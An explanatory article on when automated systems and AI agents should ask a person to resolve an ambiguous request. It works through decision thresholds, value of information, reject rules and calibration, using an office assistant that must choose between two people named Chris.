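# Asking a person to resolve ambiguity: when automated systems should defer a decision

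## What it means for a system to ask a person instead of guessing

Automated systems regularly receive instructions with more than one possible meaning. Their designers have to decide in advance whether the system will pick a meaning and act on it, do something smaller and safer, or stop and ask a person to choose. The problem is older than language models, and it occurs in spelling correctors, telephone assistants and search engines as well as in programs that write code.

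Suppose a user types "send the contract to Chris" to an office assistant, a program that can open the user's files and send mail. The address book lists two people named Chris. Chris Patel works in the company's legal department, and Chris Moreno works for the supplier on the other side of the deal. The contract is still a draft, with the company's private comments in the margin. If the assistant mails it to Moreno when the user meant Patel, the supplier reads the comments, and the message cannot be recalled. The opposite mistake gives a lawyer an unneeded attachment and makes the supplier wait a day.

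This is an *ambiguous request*, meaning one with two or more readings that fit everything the system knows and call for different actions. Ambiguity therefore depends on the system's knowledge as well as on the words. If the file is labeled "legal department only", an assistant that can see the label can rule out Moreno and doesn't need to ask, but the request remains ambiguous for an assistant that can't see it. If the only matches in the address book are two entries for Patel with the same mailbox, both readings lead to the same action, so there is nothing to ask. The readings need not be equally likely. If nineteen of the user's last twenty messages to a Chris went to Patel, the request is still ambiguous, but whether the system should ask depends on how the harm of a wrong guess compares with the burden of answering a question.

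### Missing facts, abilities and permissions

A system can also get stuck when the meaning is plain. Suppose the user writes "send the contract to Chris Patel" and the address book has no address for Patel. The assistant lacks a fact, but it can find the address in the company directory, and asking the user would only make them do the search instead. If the user wants a courier to deliver the contract on paper and the assistant can only send email, it lacks an ability and should tell the user so. If company rules forbid the assistant to email documents to outsiders without a manager's consent, it lacks permission, even though it knows who should get the contract and has the means to send it.

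Designers who treat all of these as "uncertainty" tend to choose the wrong fix. Better search can find missing facts, but it can't determine which of the two Chrises the user meant, because only the user knows that.

### Clarifying questions and approval prompts

*Deferral* means handing a decision to a person instead of making it automatically. The person may be the one who made the request or somebody else, such as the remote staff whom driverless cars consult. A system can defer to the requester in two ways. A *clarifying question*, such as "Chris Patel or Chris Moreno?", is about what the person wants. An *approval prompt*, such as "Send the contract to Chris Moreno?" with the options Yes and No, requests permission for an action the system has already chosen.

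Current *language-model agents*, which are language models that use tools to take actions such as editing files or sending messages over many steps, handle approval requests and clarifying questions separately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents both for developers who build on its agent software. Each kind of request pauses the agent until a reply arrives. For an approval request, the developer's program returns "allow" or "deny", perhaps with an edited version of the action or a rule that allows similar actions next time. For a clarifying question, the model writes one to four questions with two to four options each, and the program returns the options the user picked, or the user's own words if none fits. Users can also switch off one kind of request and keep the other. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Anthropic's coding agent can work through many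 steps without approval in its auto-approve mode and will still ask for clarification as needed.

An approval prompt can hide an ambiguity. By the time the dialog shows "Chris Moreno", the assistant has already chosen a reading, and a user who expects to see "Chris" may notice only the first name and click Yes. This is more likely because of *habituation*, the fading of attention to a prompt seen many times, and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. A question that names both men makes the user choose between them. It can still fail if the user picks carelessly or if the options leave out what the user meant, so evidence on approval prompts has to be kept separate from evidence on questions.

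### Guess, ask, do less or decline

The assistant can respond to the two Chrises in four ways. It can guess, and mail the contract to Patel because Patel gets most of the user's mail. It can ask which Chris the user meant. It can do only the part of the task that suits both readings, by attaching the contract to a draft and leaving the recipient blank for the user to fill in. Or it can decline, and report that it found two people called Chris and sent nothing. Asking and declining both leave the user with work, but picking one of two names is less work than writing the request again.

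The choice depends on several quantities. The *cost of asking*, *c*, is the time, delay and annoyance that one question causes. The *cost of a wrong reading*, *L*, is the loss when the system acts on a reading the person did not intend. The contract example has two of these, because a leak to the supplier is much worse than a stray attachment in the legal department. The *answer error rate*, *e*, is how often people answer wrongly or carelessly. The *threshold*, which lies somewhere between a coin toss and near-certainty, is the probability at which the better choice changes from one option to another, such as from asking to acting. For a threshold to work well, the probabilities that the system compares with it need *calibration*, a match between stated confidence and actual success, so that readings given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

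### A corrector that guessed and a language that would not

Programmers were arguing about whether a system should ask or guess long before assistants accepted requests in plain English. DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", repaired typing errors in Lisp programs. According to Xerox's *Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983), Warren Teitelman introduced it in 1968 in a forerunner of the Interlisp programming system.

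The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter describes how DWIM handles undefined names. When a running program reaches one, Lisp would normally halt with an error, but DWIM first compares the name with a list of names in use. It counts the letters that differ, divides by the length of the longer word and subtracts the result from one, so CONX and CONS, which differ in one letter of four, are in 75% agreement. The usual minimum is 70%, which measures how similar the spellings are, not how likely it is that the programmer meant the word.

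DWIM's response to a match depended on its mode. In trusting mode, it made most corrections without asking and printed a note of each. In cautious mode, the default, it proposed a correction and waited for approval. The manual shows how each mode handles a small program with five mistakes. In trusting mode, DWIM fixed three without asking and requested approval for the other two, where the programmer had typed a digit instead of a parenthesis. In cautious mode, it asked the user about all five, and the user replied to three. For the other two, DWIM waited a set number of seconds and then answered "yes" on the user's behalf. A user who needed more time could press the space bar to make DWIM wait indefinitely.

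In cautious mode, DWIM chose an interpretation first and then prompted the user to approve it. It handled true ties differently. Given CONZ, which is equally close to CONS and COND, the spelling corrector returned nothing and did not ask the programmer at the terminal which one was meant.

The Interlisp-D Reference Manual also argues for guessing. It says a wrong correction by DWIM does no harm, because the program had already failed and the programmer would have had to step in anyway. The programmer can interrupt, undo the change and make the repair by hand. The manual allows one exception, a mistaken correction that sets off something destructive before the user can stop it, and says no such incident had yet occurred. It bases its claim that DWIM "almost never mistakenly corrects an error" on the general experience of many users and gives no counts. The argument is sound as far as it goes,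 but it shows that guessing does little harm when the work has already stopped, the user is watching, and an undo command exists, and none of these is true of the mail to Chris.

The best-known statement of the opposite policy is in *The Zen of Python* (Peters, 2004), a list of maxims for the design of that language: "In the face of ambiguity, refuse the temptation to guess." For example, adding the number 1 to the text "1" could give the number 2 or the text "11", so Python stops with an error. It declines to choose but doesn't ask which result is wanted. The program may be running at night on a server with no one to consult, so the programmer has to specify the result in the code. This suits a language whose users write an instruction once and run it thousands of times. An office assistant receives each request once, so the same rule would produce a great many errors and leave most of the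 work to the user.

### Microsoft's guideline and its pattern

A maxim covers one response, while later design guidance tried to specify when each response fits. The most widely tested version comes from Microsoft. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) reduced 168 candidate recommendations from industry, the press and research papers to 18. Eight of these correspond to principles that Eric Horvitz, a co-author, had published twenty years earlier with his LookOut assistant. Under Guideline 10, "Scope services when in doubt", designers should have the system disambiguate or degrade the service gracefully when it is uncertain about a user's goals. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt* illustrates this with an example similar to the Chris problem, in which an assistant that places phone calls does not know whether the user wants Bill G. or Bill C., and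 asking can be less trouble than calling the wrong person.

An earlier draft of the list had a separate guideline on falling back to a human where appropriate. When the team tried the draft on 13 products and features, it found few applications of that guideline, judged it a case of Guideline 10 and merged the two. The team then asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of the final 18 guidelines in 20 popular products. They found Guideline 10 applied in, for example, an autocomplete feature that offered three or four suggestions instead of finishing the word itself. They reported no instance of it in the two social networks, and one participant remarked that it was hard to assess without knowing the underlying mechanisms. An outsider cannot tell that a system was uncertain if nothing on the screen shows it. The study shows that practitioners recognise the guideline and find it relevant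 across products, but it did not measure whether products that follow it serve people better. The tests also covered mostly graphical interfaces, and Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* says the guidelines may need changes for voice interaction and for high-stakes uses such as semi-autonomous vehicles.

The guideline has more specific design patterns under it. One of them, Microsoft's *Disambiguate before acting* (Pattern 10A), applies when the system can compute its own uncertainty and can list probable alternative interpretations without knowing which is correct. The designer sets the level of uncertainty that triggers a question. The pattern advises against interrupting when confidence is high enough and suggests suppressing the feature altogether when confidence is extremely low, so the system should ask only when its confidence falls between the two.

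The office assistant easily meets the condition about listing interpretations, since it can take them from the address book. For a request like "make the contract friendlier", no such list exists, so the system has to come up with possible meanings before it can offer them.

Microsoft names six pitfalls. The dialog interrupts the user's flow, so designers should use it cautiously. A failed question can lead to another, in an endless loop. The options may be irrelevant or too similar, or come in a confusing order. Users may not see how to select an option, or how to get more options when none fits. Microsoft advises keeping a small fixed set of options in the same order every time, and putting the most probable option first when the set is large and open. The pattern doesn't give a number for the threshold or a way to work one out.

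For the endless loop, Microsoft points to a related pattern, *Avoid cold starts by eliciting user preferences* (2021), in which the system asks about preferences in advance. Users still have to answer questions, only earlier, and Microsoft warns that eliciting preferences is cumbersome and tells designers to do it sparingly. When uncertainty is too high for any action, Microsoft's *Fall back to other strategies* recommends switching to an older or simpler method, or handing control to the user or to support staff with enough notice to react.

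One of Microsoft's own examples falls between asking and acting. When someone searches Google for "stir fry", which is both a dish and a song by the group Migos, the search page shows results for both, so no one has to answer a question. That works because an extra search result is barely an inconvenience, whereas mailing the contract to both Chrises would guarantee the leak.

### Why a coding agent stops

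There is some direct evidence of what prompts today's agents to stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) sampled 500,000 completed turns from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and sorted the reasons the agent stopped. A turn is the work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops. The table below lists those reasons and adds what the agent lacked in each case.

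| Reason for stopping | Share | What the agent lacked |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% | The user's preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | A fact |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user's meaning |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval or confirmation before an action | 11% | Permission |

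Only about one stop in eight came from a request that was itself vague. The largest group came from requests that may have had a clear goal but left the method open, such as a request for a login page that doesn't say how people should sign in. Both kinds of stop call for clarifying questions, because the agent needs to know what the person wants, and together they make up 48% of the total. Another third of the stops were for facts or access, which a question about meaning would not have provided.

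The 11% for approval is probably a poor measure of how often users see approval prompts. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, and those prompts can appear mid-turn, but the sample includes only turns that had ended.

Claude read each pause in context, gave a reason for it and grouped similar reasons. The researchers then merged some closely related groups and edited their names. They could not inspect the underlying conversations because of privacy rules, and the groups do not cover every stop. The shares therefore reflect one model's interpretation of why an agent from the same company stopped, and small differences between rows, such as 13% and 12%, mean little.

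The shares also don't show whether the stops were worthwhile. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which Anthropic takes as a sign of some calibration. The company adds that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the count. One advantage of the data is that they come from real users with their own work to finish, whereas most laboratory tests use a *simulated user*, a program that answers an agent's questions. But these users were mostly programmers, using one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the 13% depends on that training as well as on how vague people's requests were.

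## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

With Microsoft's pattern, designers have to find for themselves the middle range of confidence in which a system should ask. Horvitz had already shown how to calculate such a range in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

His example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail program that helped with appointments. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule a meeting. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment from the text of the message without asking. If the user didn't answer its question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on the estimated probability, then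 made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Horvitz's rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Each of LookOut's options has two outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the user wants it, the expected utility of an option is

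*p* × (utility if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if not wanted).

Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 but gives no figures for LookOut. The figures in this table are made up to show how the rule works.

| Option | Utility if wanted | Utility if not wanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 1 − 0.7*p* |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1*p* |
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |

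Acting is ideal if the user wanted an appointment and the worst choice if they didn't, because a calendar window then covers the message they were reading. Doing nothing is ideal if the user wanted nothing. If they did want help, they can still open the calendar by hand, so doing nothing scores 0.3 rather than 0. Asking always has a small downside, but it never turns out very badly.

The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the best option at any *p* is the one with the highest line. Doing nothing and asking are equally good where 1 − 0.7*p* = 0.8 + 0.1*p*, which gives *p* = 0.25. Asking and acting are equally good where 0.8 + 0.1*p* = *p*, which gives *p* = 0.89. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.89, and act above 0.89. At *p* = 0.6, asking is worth 0.86, acting 0.60 and doing nothing 0.58. Without the option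 of asking, there would be a single threshold at 0.59, and the system's expected utility would be lowest there.

The range for asking depends on what the user is doing. Suppose the user is busy, so asking is worth only 0.7 if they want the service and 0.6 if they don't. The thresholds move to 0.50 and 0.67. If those values fall to 0.6 and 0.5, the range vanishes, because asking is no better than doing nothing until *p* reaches 0.63, and at that point acting is better than both. The system should then act above 0.59, do nothing below it, and never ask.

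Horvitz points out that the other utilities also depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar is worse for someone absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and less of a nuisance on a large screen, which lowers it. When a user is in a hurry, failing to give wanted help is worse, so the system should act at a lower probability that they want it. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz reports no trial of whether the calculated thresholds served people better than simpler ones, so the paper is a source for the method but not for any particular range.

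*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applies the same two thresholds to medicine. A physician who suspects a disease can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. The paper derives a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. Including reliability is an advantage over LookOut's simple diagram, because a user's answer can be wrong, just as a test result can.

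### Choosing between readings

LookOut had to determine whether the user wanted a service at all. When a user tells an assistant to "send the contract to Chris", the user does want something, and the assistant has to determine which of two things it is. From here on, *p* is the probability of the most likely reading.

If the assistant guesses, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so guessing loses (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, where *L* is the cost of a wrong reading. If it asks, it pays *c*, the cost of asking, every time. The user then answers wrongly with probability *e*, and the assistant acts on a wrong reading anyway. Asking therefore loses *c* + *e* × *L* on average. It is the better choice when

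(1 − *p* − *e*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the user meant Chris Patel, users answer wrongly 2% of the time, and a question costs $1 of the user's time and patience. Then 1 − *p* − *e* is 0.08, and asking is worthwhile if a wrong reading costs more than $12.50. Solving the same formula for *p* gives the confidence below which the assistant should ask.

| Cost of a wrong reading | Ask when *p* is below |
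|---|---|
| $2 | 0.48 |
| $5 | 0.78 |
| $12.50 | 0.90 |
| $100 | 0.97 |
| $10,000 | 0.98 |

With only two readings, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so at $2 the assistant should never ask. The threshold never exceeds 0.98, however much is at stake, because above that level the user's answers would be wrong more often than the assistant's guesses. Asking is justified there only if *e* is reduced, for example with a question that is harder to answer carelessly.

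The formula has only one *L*, but sending the contract to the wrong person could cause either of two losses: a day's delay if the assistant wrongly mails Patel, or a leak if it wrongly mails Chris Moreno at the supplier. If the delay costs $50 and the leak costs $5,000, with *c* still $1 and *e* still 2%, the expected losses are as follows.

| Choice | Patel 90% likely | Moreno 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
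| Mail Patel | $5.00 | $45.00 |
| Mail Moreno | $4,500.00 | $500.00 |
| Ask | $91.10 | $11.90 |

When Moreno is 90% likely, asking is clearly best, and if the assistant couldn't ask, it should mail Patel even though he is less likely. When Patel is 90% likely, asking is much worse than mailing him, because it introduces the risk that a user who meant Patel will pick Moreno by mistake. This happens with 2% of those users and accounts for $90 of the $91.10 expected loss from asking. Designers who use the short formula should check that a wrong answer does about as much harm as a wrong guess. If it doesn't, they should calculate the expected loss of each option separately.

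### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can name a character or reject it, which usually means leaving it to a person. Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the best possible rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of categories. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs some fraction of that, the system should reject when its highest probability is no more than 1 minus the rejection cost. This cost may differ from case to case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no decision. At a rejection cost of 0.2, the system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2,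 and otherwise rejects.

In the terms used for the contract, the rejection cost is *c* divided by *L*, and Chow's rule is the formula with *e* set to zero. Chow's rule therefore favors asking slightly too much, since it treats a rejected case as costing the same whatever the person then does with it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) covers a more general setting, in which one model can pass a case to a second model that also makes mistakes. Passing it on is best when the expected reduction in errors exceeds the cost of using the second model. If a person takes the second model's place, the reduction is (1 − *e*) − *p*, which gives the same formula. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) reaches the same condition for an agent that finds a statement contradicting its record of the user's preferences. Asking beats every rule that doesn't ask when the cost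 of the question plus the answer error is below the lowest error rate achievable without asking.

All of these rules need *p* to be a true probability. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are in practice. An overconfident system asks too seldom. If *L* is $20, *c* is $1 and *e* is 2%, the system should ask when *p* is below 0.93. An assistant that reports 95% confidence won't ask, but if it is right only 85% of the time in such cases, it loses an average of $1.60 more per case than it would by asking.

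However, the exact value of *p* matters only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes that at a rejection cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since the system answers either way. Small errors close to the threshold also do little harm, because asking and guessing are about equally good there. Obtaining the probabilities is a separate problem that belongs with detecting ambiguity.

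### The value of information

Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) puts the same comparison in its most general form. Howard's example is a company bidding for a construction contract that could pay to learn the lowest rival bid. The most it should pay is the difference between two expected profits, one if it can choose its bid after learning the figure and one if it has to choose now. For a question to a user, this gives

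value of a question = (expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer) − (expected utility of the best action now).

The first term is an average over all the answers the user might give, and the system should ask if the value exceeds *c*. In the LookOut example, the best action without asking is worth 0.60 at *p* = 0.6. A true answer would let the system do the right thing every time, for a utility of 1, so the information is worth 0.40. In the table, asking lowers utility by 0.1 if the user wants help and by 0.2 if the user doesn't, or 0.14 on average. The net gain is 0.26, the same difference between asking and acting found earlier.

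A question has value only if some answer would change what the system does. This also explains why the contract formula goes negative at very high confidence. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure the user means Patel, and it asks in 10,000 such cases. In 9,900 of them the user means Patel, but 198 of those users carelessly answer "Moreno". In the other 100 the user means Moreno, and 98 say so. An answer of "Moreno" is then wrong about two times out of three, and the assistant would do better to ignore it. Asking users a question and then overriding their answer isn't acceptable, so the assistant should not ask.

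Many systems ask questions to reduce their uncertainty, which is a different aim. An assistant may have no idea whether the user prefers dates written as 5 December or 12/5, and an answer would remove a lot of uncertainty without affecting where the contract goes. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that makes this difference measurable. An agent has to draw up a plan from a brief and some records, while a human operator holds further facts. Because the task is an optimization problem, a solver can compute how much worse the plan could turn out if a given fact stays unknown. The benchmark also includes facts that don't change the plan, as controls. A designer whose system plans deliveries or rosters can calculate *L* in the same way, but no solver is available for most office requests.

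Researchers have begun to have language models do this calculation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) introduced a method called REVOIR in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The model lists possible intentions behind a request and weights them, then simulates the user's answers to candidate questions and scores the response it would give after each. It asks a question only if the resulting score, minus a penalty for the messages, is higher than the score for responding immediately. The test used ambiguous questions from a set of 2,000, with a language model playing the user. Two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty reached about the same correctness as REVOIR with GPT-5.4-mini, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

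REVOIR also accounts for what the system can learn by acting. In one version of the test, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR asked fewer questions in that version, and its total number of questions and corrections also fell, while the total rose for every other method compared. In the contract formula, an easy correction reduces *L* to little more than the effort of making the correction, as an undo command does.

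In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a similar method with simpler rules at five different penalties per question. The tasks were guessing an animal, where a correct guess scored 1 point, and diagnosing an illness, where it scored 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, the best simple rule was a confidence threshold of 0.9 at penalties of 0.01 and 0.02 points, a fixed five questions at 0.05, a threshold of 0.5 at 0.10, and no questions at 0.20. Any single threshold would therefore have been the wrong choice at most of these penalties. The calculated rule needed no tuning and beat the best simple rule by 0.34 to 1.36 points at the three lowest penalties.

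The method lost at the two highest penalties per question, by 0.90 and 0.96 points. At a penalty of 0.20 it ended below zero, so it would have done better by never asking. That shouldn't happen on average if the probabilities are correct, because the rule asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnosis than for animals, although they consider the method robust to this.

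Both methods look only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as a limitation of theirs. Suppose a request leaves open which of two Chrises and which of two drafts the user meant, all combinations are equally likely, and the job is worth $20 only if the assistant gets both right. A blind guess is worth $5 on average, one answer raises that to $10, and two answers raise it to $20. If each question costs $6, a one-step rule never asks, because the first answer adds only $5, even though asking both questions would add $15 for $12.

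### Estimating the numbers from logs

A designer with a running product can avoid much of the theory by measuring how often people's answers differ from the system's best guess. The system has to record that guess before it asks each question.

Suppose an assistant asked a question about 1,200 of 10,000 requests, and 180 of the answers (15%) differed from its best guess. If a question costs $1 and a wrong reading costs $20, the questions cost $1,200 and prevented $3,600 in losses, for a net gain of $2,400. Questions pay for themselves when they change the system's choice more often than the break-even rate, *c* divided by *L*, which is 5% here. This calculation uses the observed rate of changed choices, so it doesn't require an estimate of *p*.

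The 15% is an average, so some groups of questions may still lose money. If 1,000 of the questions produced 174 of the differing answers and the other 200 produced only 6, those 200 had a rate of 3% and lost $80. Sorting the questions by the system's confidence, or by type of request, and comparing each group's rate with 5% would show which groups lose money. The designer can use the same test to decide whether to ask about cases where the system is less in doubt. If the next 1,000 cases in order of doubt would give differing answers 4% of the time, asking about them would prevent 40 wrong readings, worth $800, but cost $1,000, so the designer should not ask about them.

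The 4% can't be calculated from the ordinary log, because the system didn't ask about those cases and so has no answers from them. The same is true of all 8,800 requests on which it acted without asking. Some users will have noticed a mistake and complained or redone the work, but others will have missed it or fixed it without telling anyone. A team that studies only the questions the system asked can identify the unnecessary ones but not the cases where it should have asked, so over time the team will tend to make the system ask less. The remedy is to audit a random sample of the requests that the system would normally handle without asking. The system can ask the user anyway, or someone can check afterwards whether the result was what the user wanted.

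The sample has to be fairly large. Forty differing answers in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 5.4%, a range that includes the 5% break-even point. An audit of 200 cases drawn from all 8,800 would show only whether something is badly wrong. It makes sense to take most of the sample from cases where the system came close to asking. The audit still won't show whether a rate very close to 5% is above or below break-even, but that is acceptable because little money depends on it.

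Careless answers distort the count as well. An answer can differ from the best guess because the guess was wrong or because the user slipped, and a slip replaces a correct guess with a wrong action. If there are two readings and 2% of answers are careless, a 15% rate of differing answers means that the guess was wrong about 13.5% of the time. The gain on the 1,200 questions falls from $2,400 to about $1,570, and the break-even rate rises from 5% to 8.7%. Slips have the largest effect where few answers differ, because they then make up much of the difference. A team can estimate the rate of careless answers, *e*, by looking for answers that users later reversed. It should estimate *e* again if it starts asking more often, because the rate may change.

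### Guessed utilities

The $1 cost of a question and the $20 cost of a wrong reading are guesses, but only their ratio matters, which makes guessing easier. A designer has to judge how many questions a user would put up with to avoid one wrong reading, which is 20 in this example.

Horvitz observes that designers and users can set thresholds directly, without estimating how bad errors and questions are, but that any such threshold still implies utilities. If people's answers are reliable, a threshold of 0.95 implies that a wrong reading is as bad as 20 questions, and 0.99 implies 100. A team that picked 0.99 because it sounds safe may not agree that a wrong reading is that bad.

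A team can get a better estimate of *c* by asking users what they would pay to avoid an interruption. Users of *Bayesphone*, a 2005 system for deciding when a mobile phone should interrupt its owner, stated how many dollars they would pay to avoid a ringing phone. They gave separate values for high-, moderate- and low-cost interruptions and marked the meetings in their calendars accordingly. Stated willingness to pay is a rough guide, but it distinguishes a board meeting from a free afternoon. For *L*, a team can add up the time that users and support staff spend repairing wrong readings.

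It also helps to calculate the value of *L*, the cost of a wrong reading, at which the decision would change. The 1,200 questions in the log are worth asking as long as *L* is above $6.67, so asking them would still be right if the team's $20 estimate were nearly three times too high. The decision about the next 1,000 cases is much less certain, because asking becomes worthwhile once *L* passes $25, which is close to the estimate. The team should spend its effort on estimating *L* for cases like those.

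### Rare disasters

A harder objection is that a log can miss rare, large losses. Suppose one wrong reading in 5,000 leads to a loss of $500,000, say because a confidential file reaches a competitor. That raises the average cost of a wrong reading from $20 to $120. Yet a log with 180 wrong readings has a 96% chance of containing no such case. The team would then see an average of $20, set the break-even rate at 5%, and not ask about the next 1,000 cases. The right break-even rate is 0.8%, and asking about those cases would gain $3,800.

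Logs are therefore a poor source for *L* when an action can do great and lasting damage. Payments, deletions and mail to outsiders need their own estimates, based on what could happen rather than what has happened so far. Pooling them with harmless requests gives one *L* that is too low for the dangerous actions and too high for the rest.

Even a correct average may not be enough to decide whether a question is worth asking, because attitudes to risk also matter. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* points out that people typically measure the value of information in money and assume risk neutrality, which treats a certain loss of $100 as equivalent to a 1-in-5,000 chance of losing $500,000. If the larger loss would bankrupt a small firm, the firm should pay more than $100 to avoid that risk. When attitudes to risk matter, ranking questions by the increase in expected utility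 can give a different order from ranking them by the highest price one should pay for the information. The paper advises against using the increase in expected utility to compare information across decisions.

Setting *L* very high for every action doesn't solve the problem. If *L* is $500,000 and users always answer correctly, the assistant would ask whenever it was less than 99.9998% sure, which in practice means every time. If users answer incorrectly 2% of the time, the formula still gives a limit of 0.98, and the remaining risk comes from their mistakes. For the most harmful actions, it makes more sense to reduce the damage with a delay before sending or a way to undo than to rely on one more question.

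### Annoyance that adds up

The formula sets the penalty for each question as if it were the only one, although the tenth question of the day is probably more irritating than the first. Dong and colleagues' method also applies a fixed penalty per question, which they call a simplification that research with users should refine.

Suppose the first question of the day costs $1 and each further one costs 20 cents more than the last. If every question is worth $1.60 before subtracting its cost, all of them pass the formula with *c* fixed at $1, and ten questions appear to yield a net gain of $6. They actually cost $19 and bring in $16, a loss of $3. The assistant should have stopped after the third question, because the fourth only breaks even.

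A rising *c* still isn't quite enough, because it ignores the questions the assistant may need to ask later. If the assistant asks its three low-*c* questions about small matters before lunch, *c* will be higher when it has to ask about the contract in the afternoon. The *c* for each question should therefore include how much it raises *c* for later ones, as well as its own nuisance. Designers can approximate this with a daily allowance of questions and a break-even rate high enough that the allowance usually lasts, with an exception for serious mistakes. They can use the log to help set the allowance if it records how many questions each user had already received that day.

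Users may also switch the questions off, and a count of answered questions doesn't include that loss. If one question in a thousand leads a user to do this, and that user's future questions would have been worth $500, each question costs another 50 cents on average.

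## Detecting that a request has more than one reading

The formulas for deciding whether to ask all start from the probability of each reading, so an assistant that has considered only one Chris cannot use them. It first has to find the possible readings and then estimate how likely each one is. Designers have three main ways to make it do this.

### Confidence scores with a cut-off

The simplest method gives the system's best guess a confidence score and asks the user whenever the score falls below a cut-off. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and the score can be the product of these probabilities. But long phrases then score lower than short ones just because they have more pieces, so Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) rejected this score in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Most commercial models also don't provide these probabilities. The alternative is to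 have the model state its confidence along with its answer.

Agents' stated confidence tends to be much too high. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested agents on online shopping, simulated household chores and copies of real websites, and had them state their confidence at every step. With GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the tasks and the wording of the instructions. With a gap of 0.24, an agent that says it is 90% sure would succeed only about 66% of the time. Matsnev considers such scores useful for ranking cases but not as probabilities.

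A designer can correct the assistant's stated confidence if there are enough past cases with known outcomes. If the assistant was right in 70% of the cases where it stated 95% confidence, the designer should treat a stated 95% as 70%. The correction has to be redone when the model or the mix of requests changes.

It can't fix the other weakness of a single score, which is that the score may be low because the request is unclear or because the task is hard.

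### Sampling interpretations

The second method has the model produce several interpretations and measures how much they differ. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, call their version Intent-Sim. The model writes one clarifying question about the request, then answers it ten times as the user, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A second, smaller model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if one implies the other. Each group stands for a reading, and its share of the answers is the estimated probability of that reading.

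In one example, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, which has different words for the trunk of a car and a storage chest. The clarifying question was what type of trunk the user meant. Of the simulated answers, 60% described the back of a car and 40% a storage chest.

Intent-Sim turns the shares into a single measure of spread, their entropy:

entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

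Suppose the office assistant draws eight samples for "send the contract to Chris", and the recipient is Patel in six and Moreno in two. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits. It would be zero if the recipient were the same in all eight and 1 bit if the samples were split evenly between the two.

| Split of eight samples | Entropy (bits) | Chance that the best guess is wrong |
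|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 and 1 | 0.54 | 12.5% |
| 6 and 2 | 0.81 | 25% |
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 1.06 | 25% |

In the last two rows, entropy is higher for the three-way split than for the even split, even though a guess would be wrong half as often. The cost formula uses the share of the largest group, so a system that weighs costs should use that share instead of entropy.

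Eight samples give only a rough estimate. If the model gives the Moreno reading a probability of 10%, all eight samples will be Patel 43% of the time, and the assistant will miss the reading that matters most. With 30 samples this happens 4% of the time, but sampling takes nearly four times as much computation. More samples also don't correct the model's estimate of what people usually mean, which may be wrong for this user.

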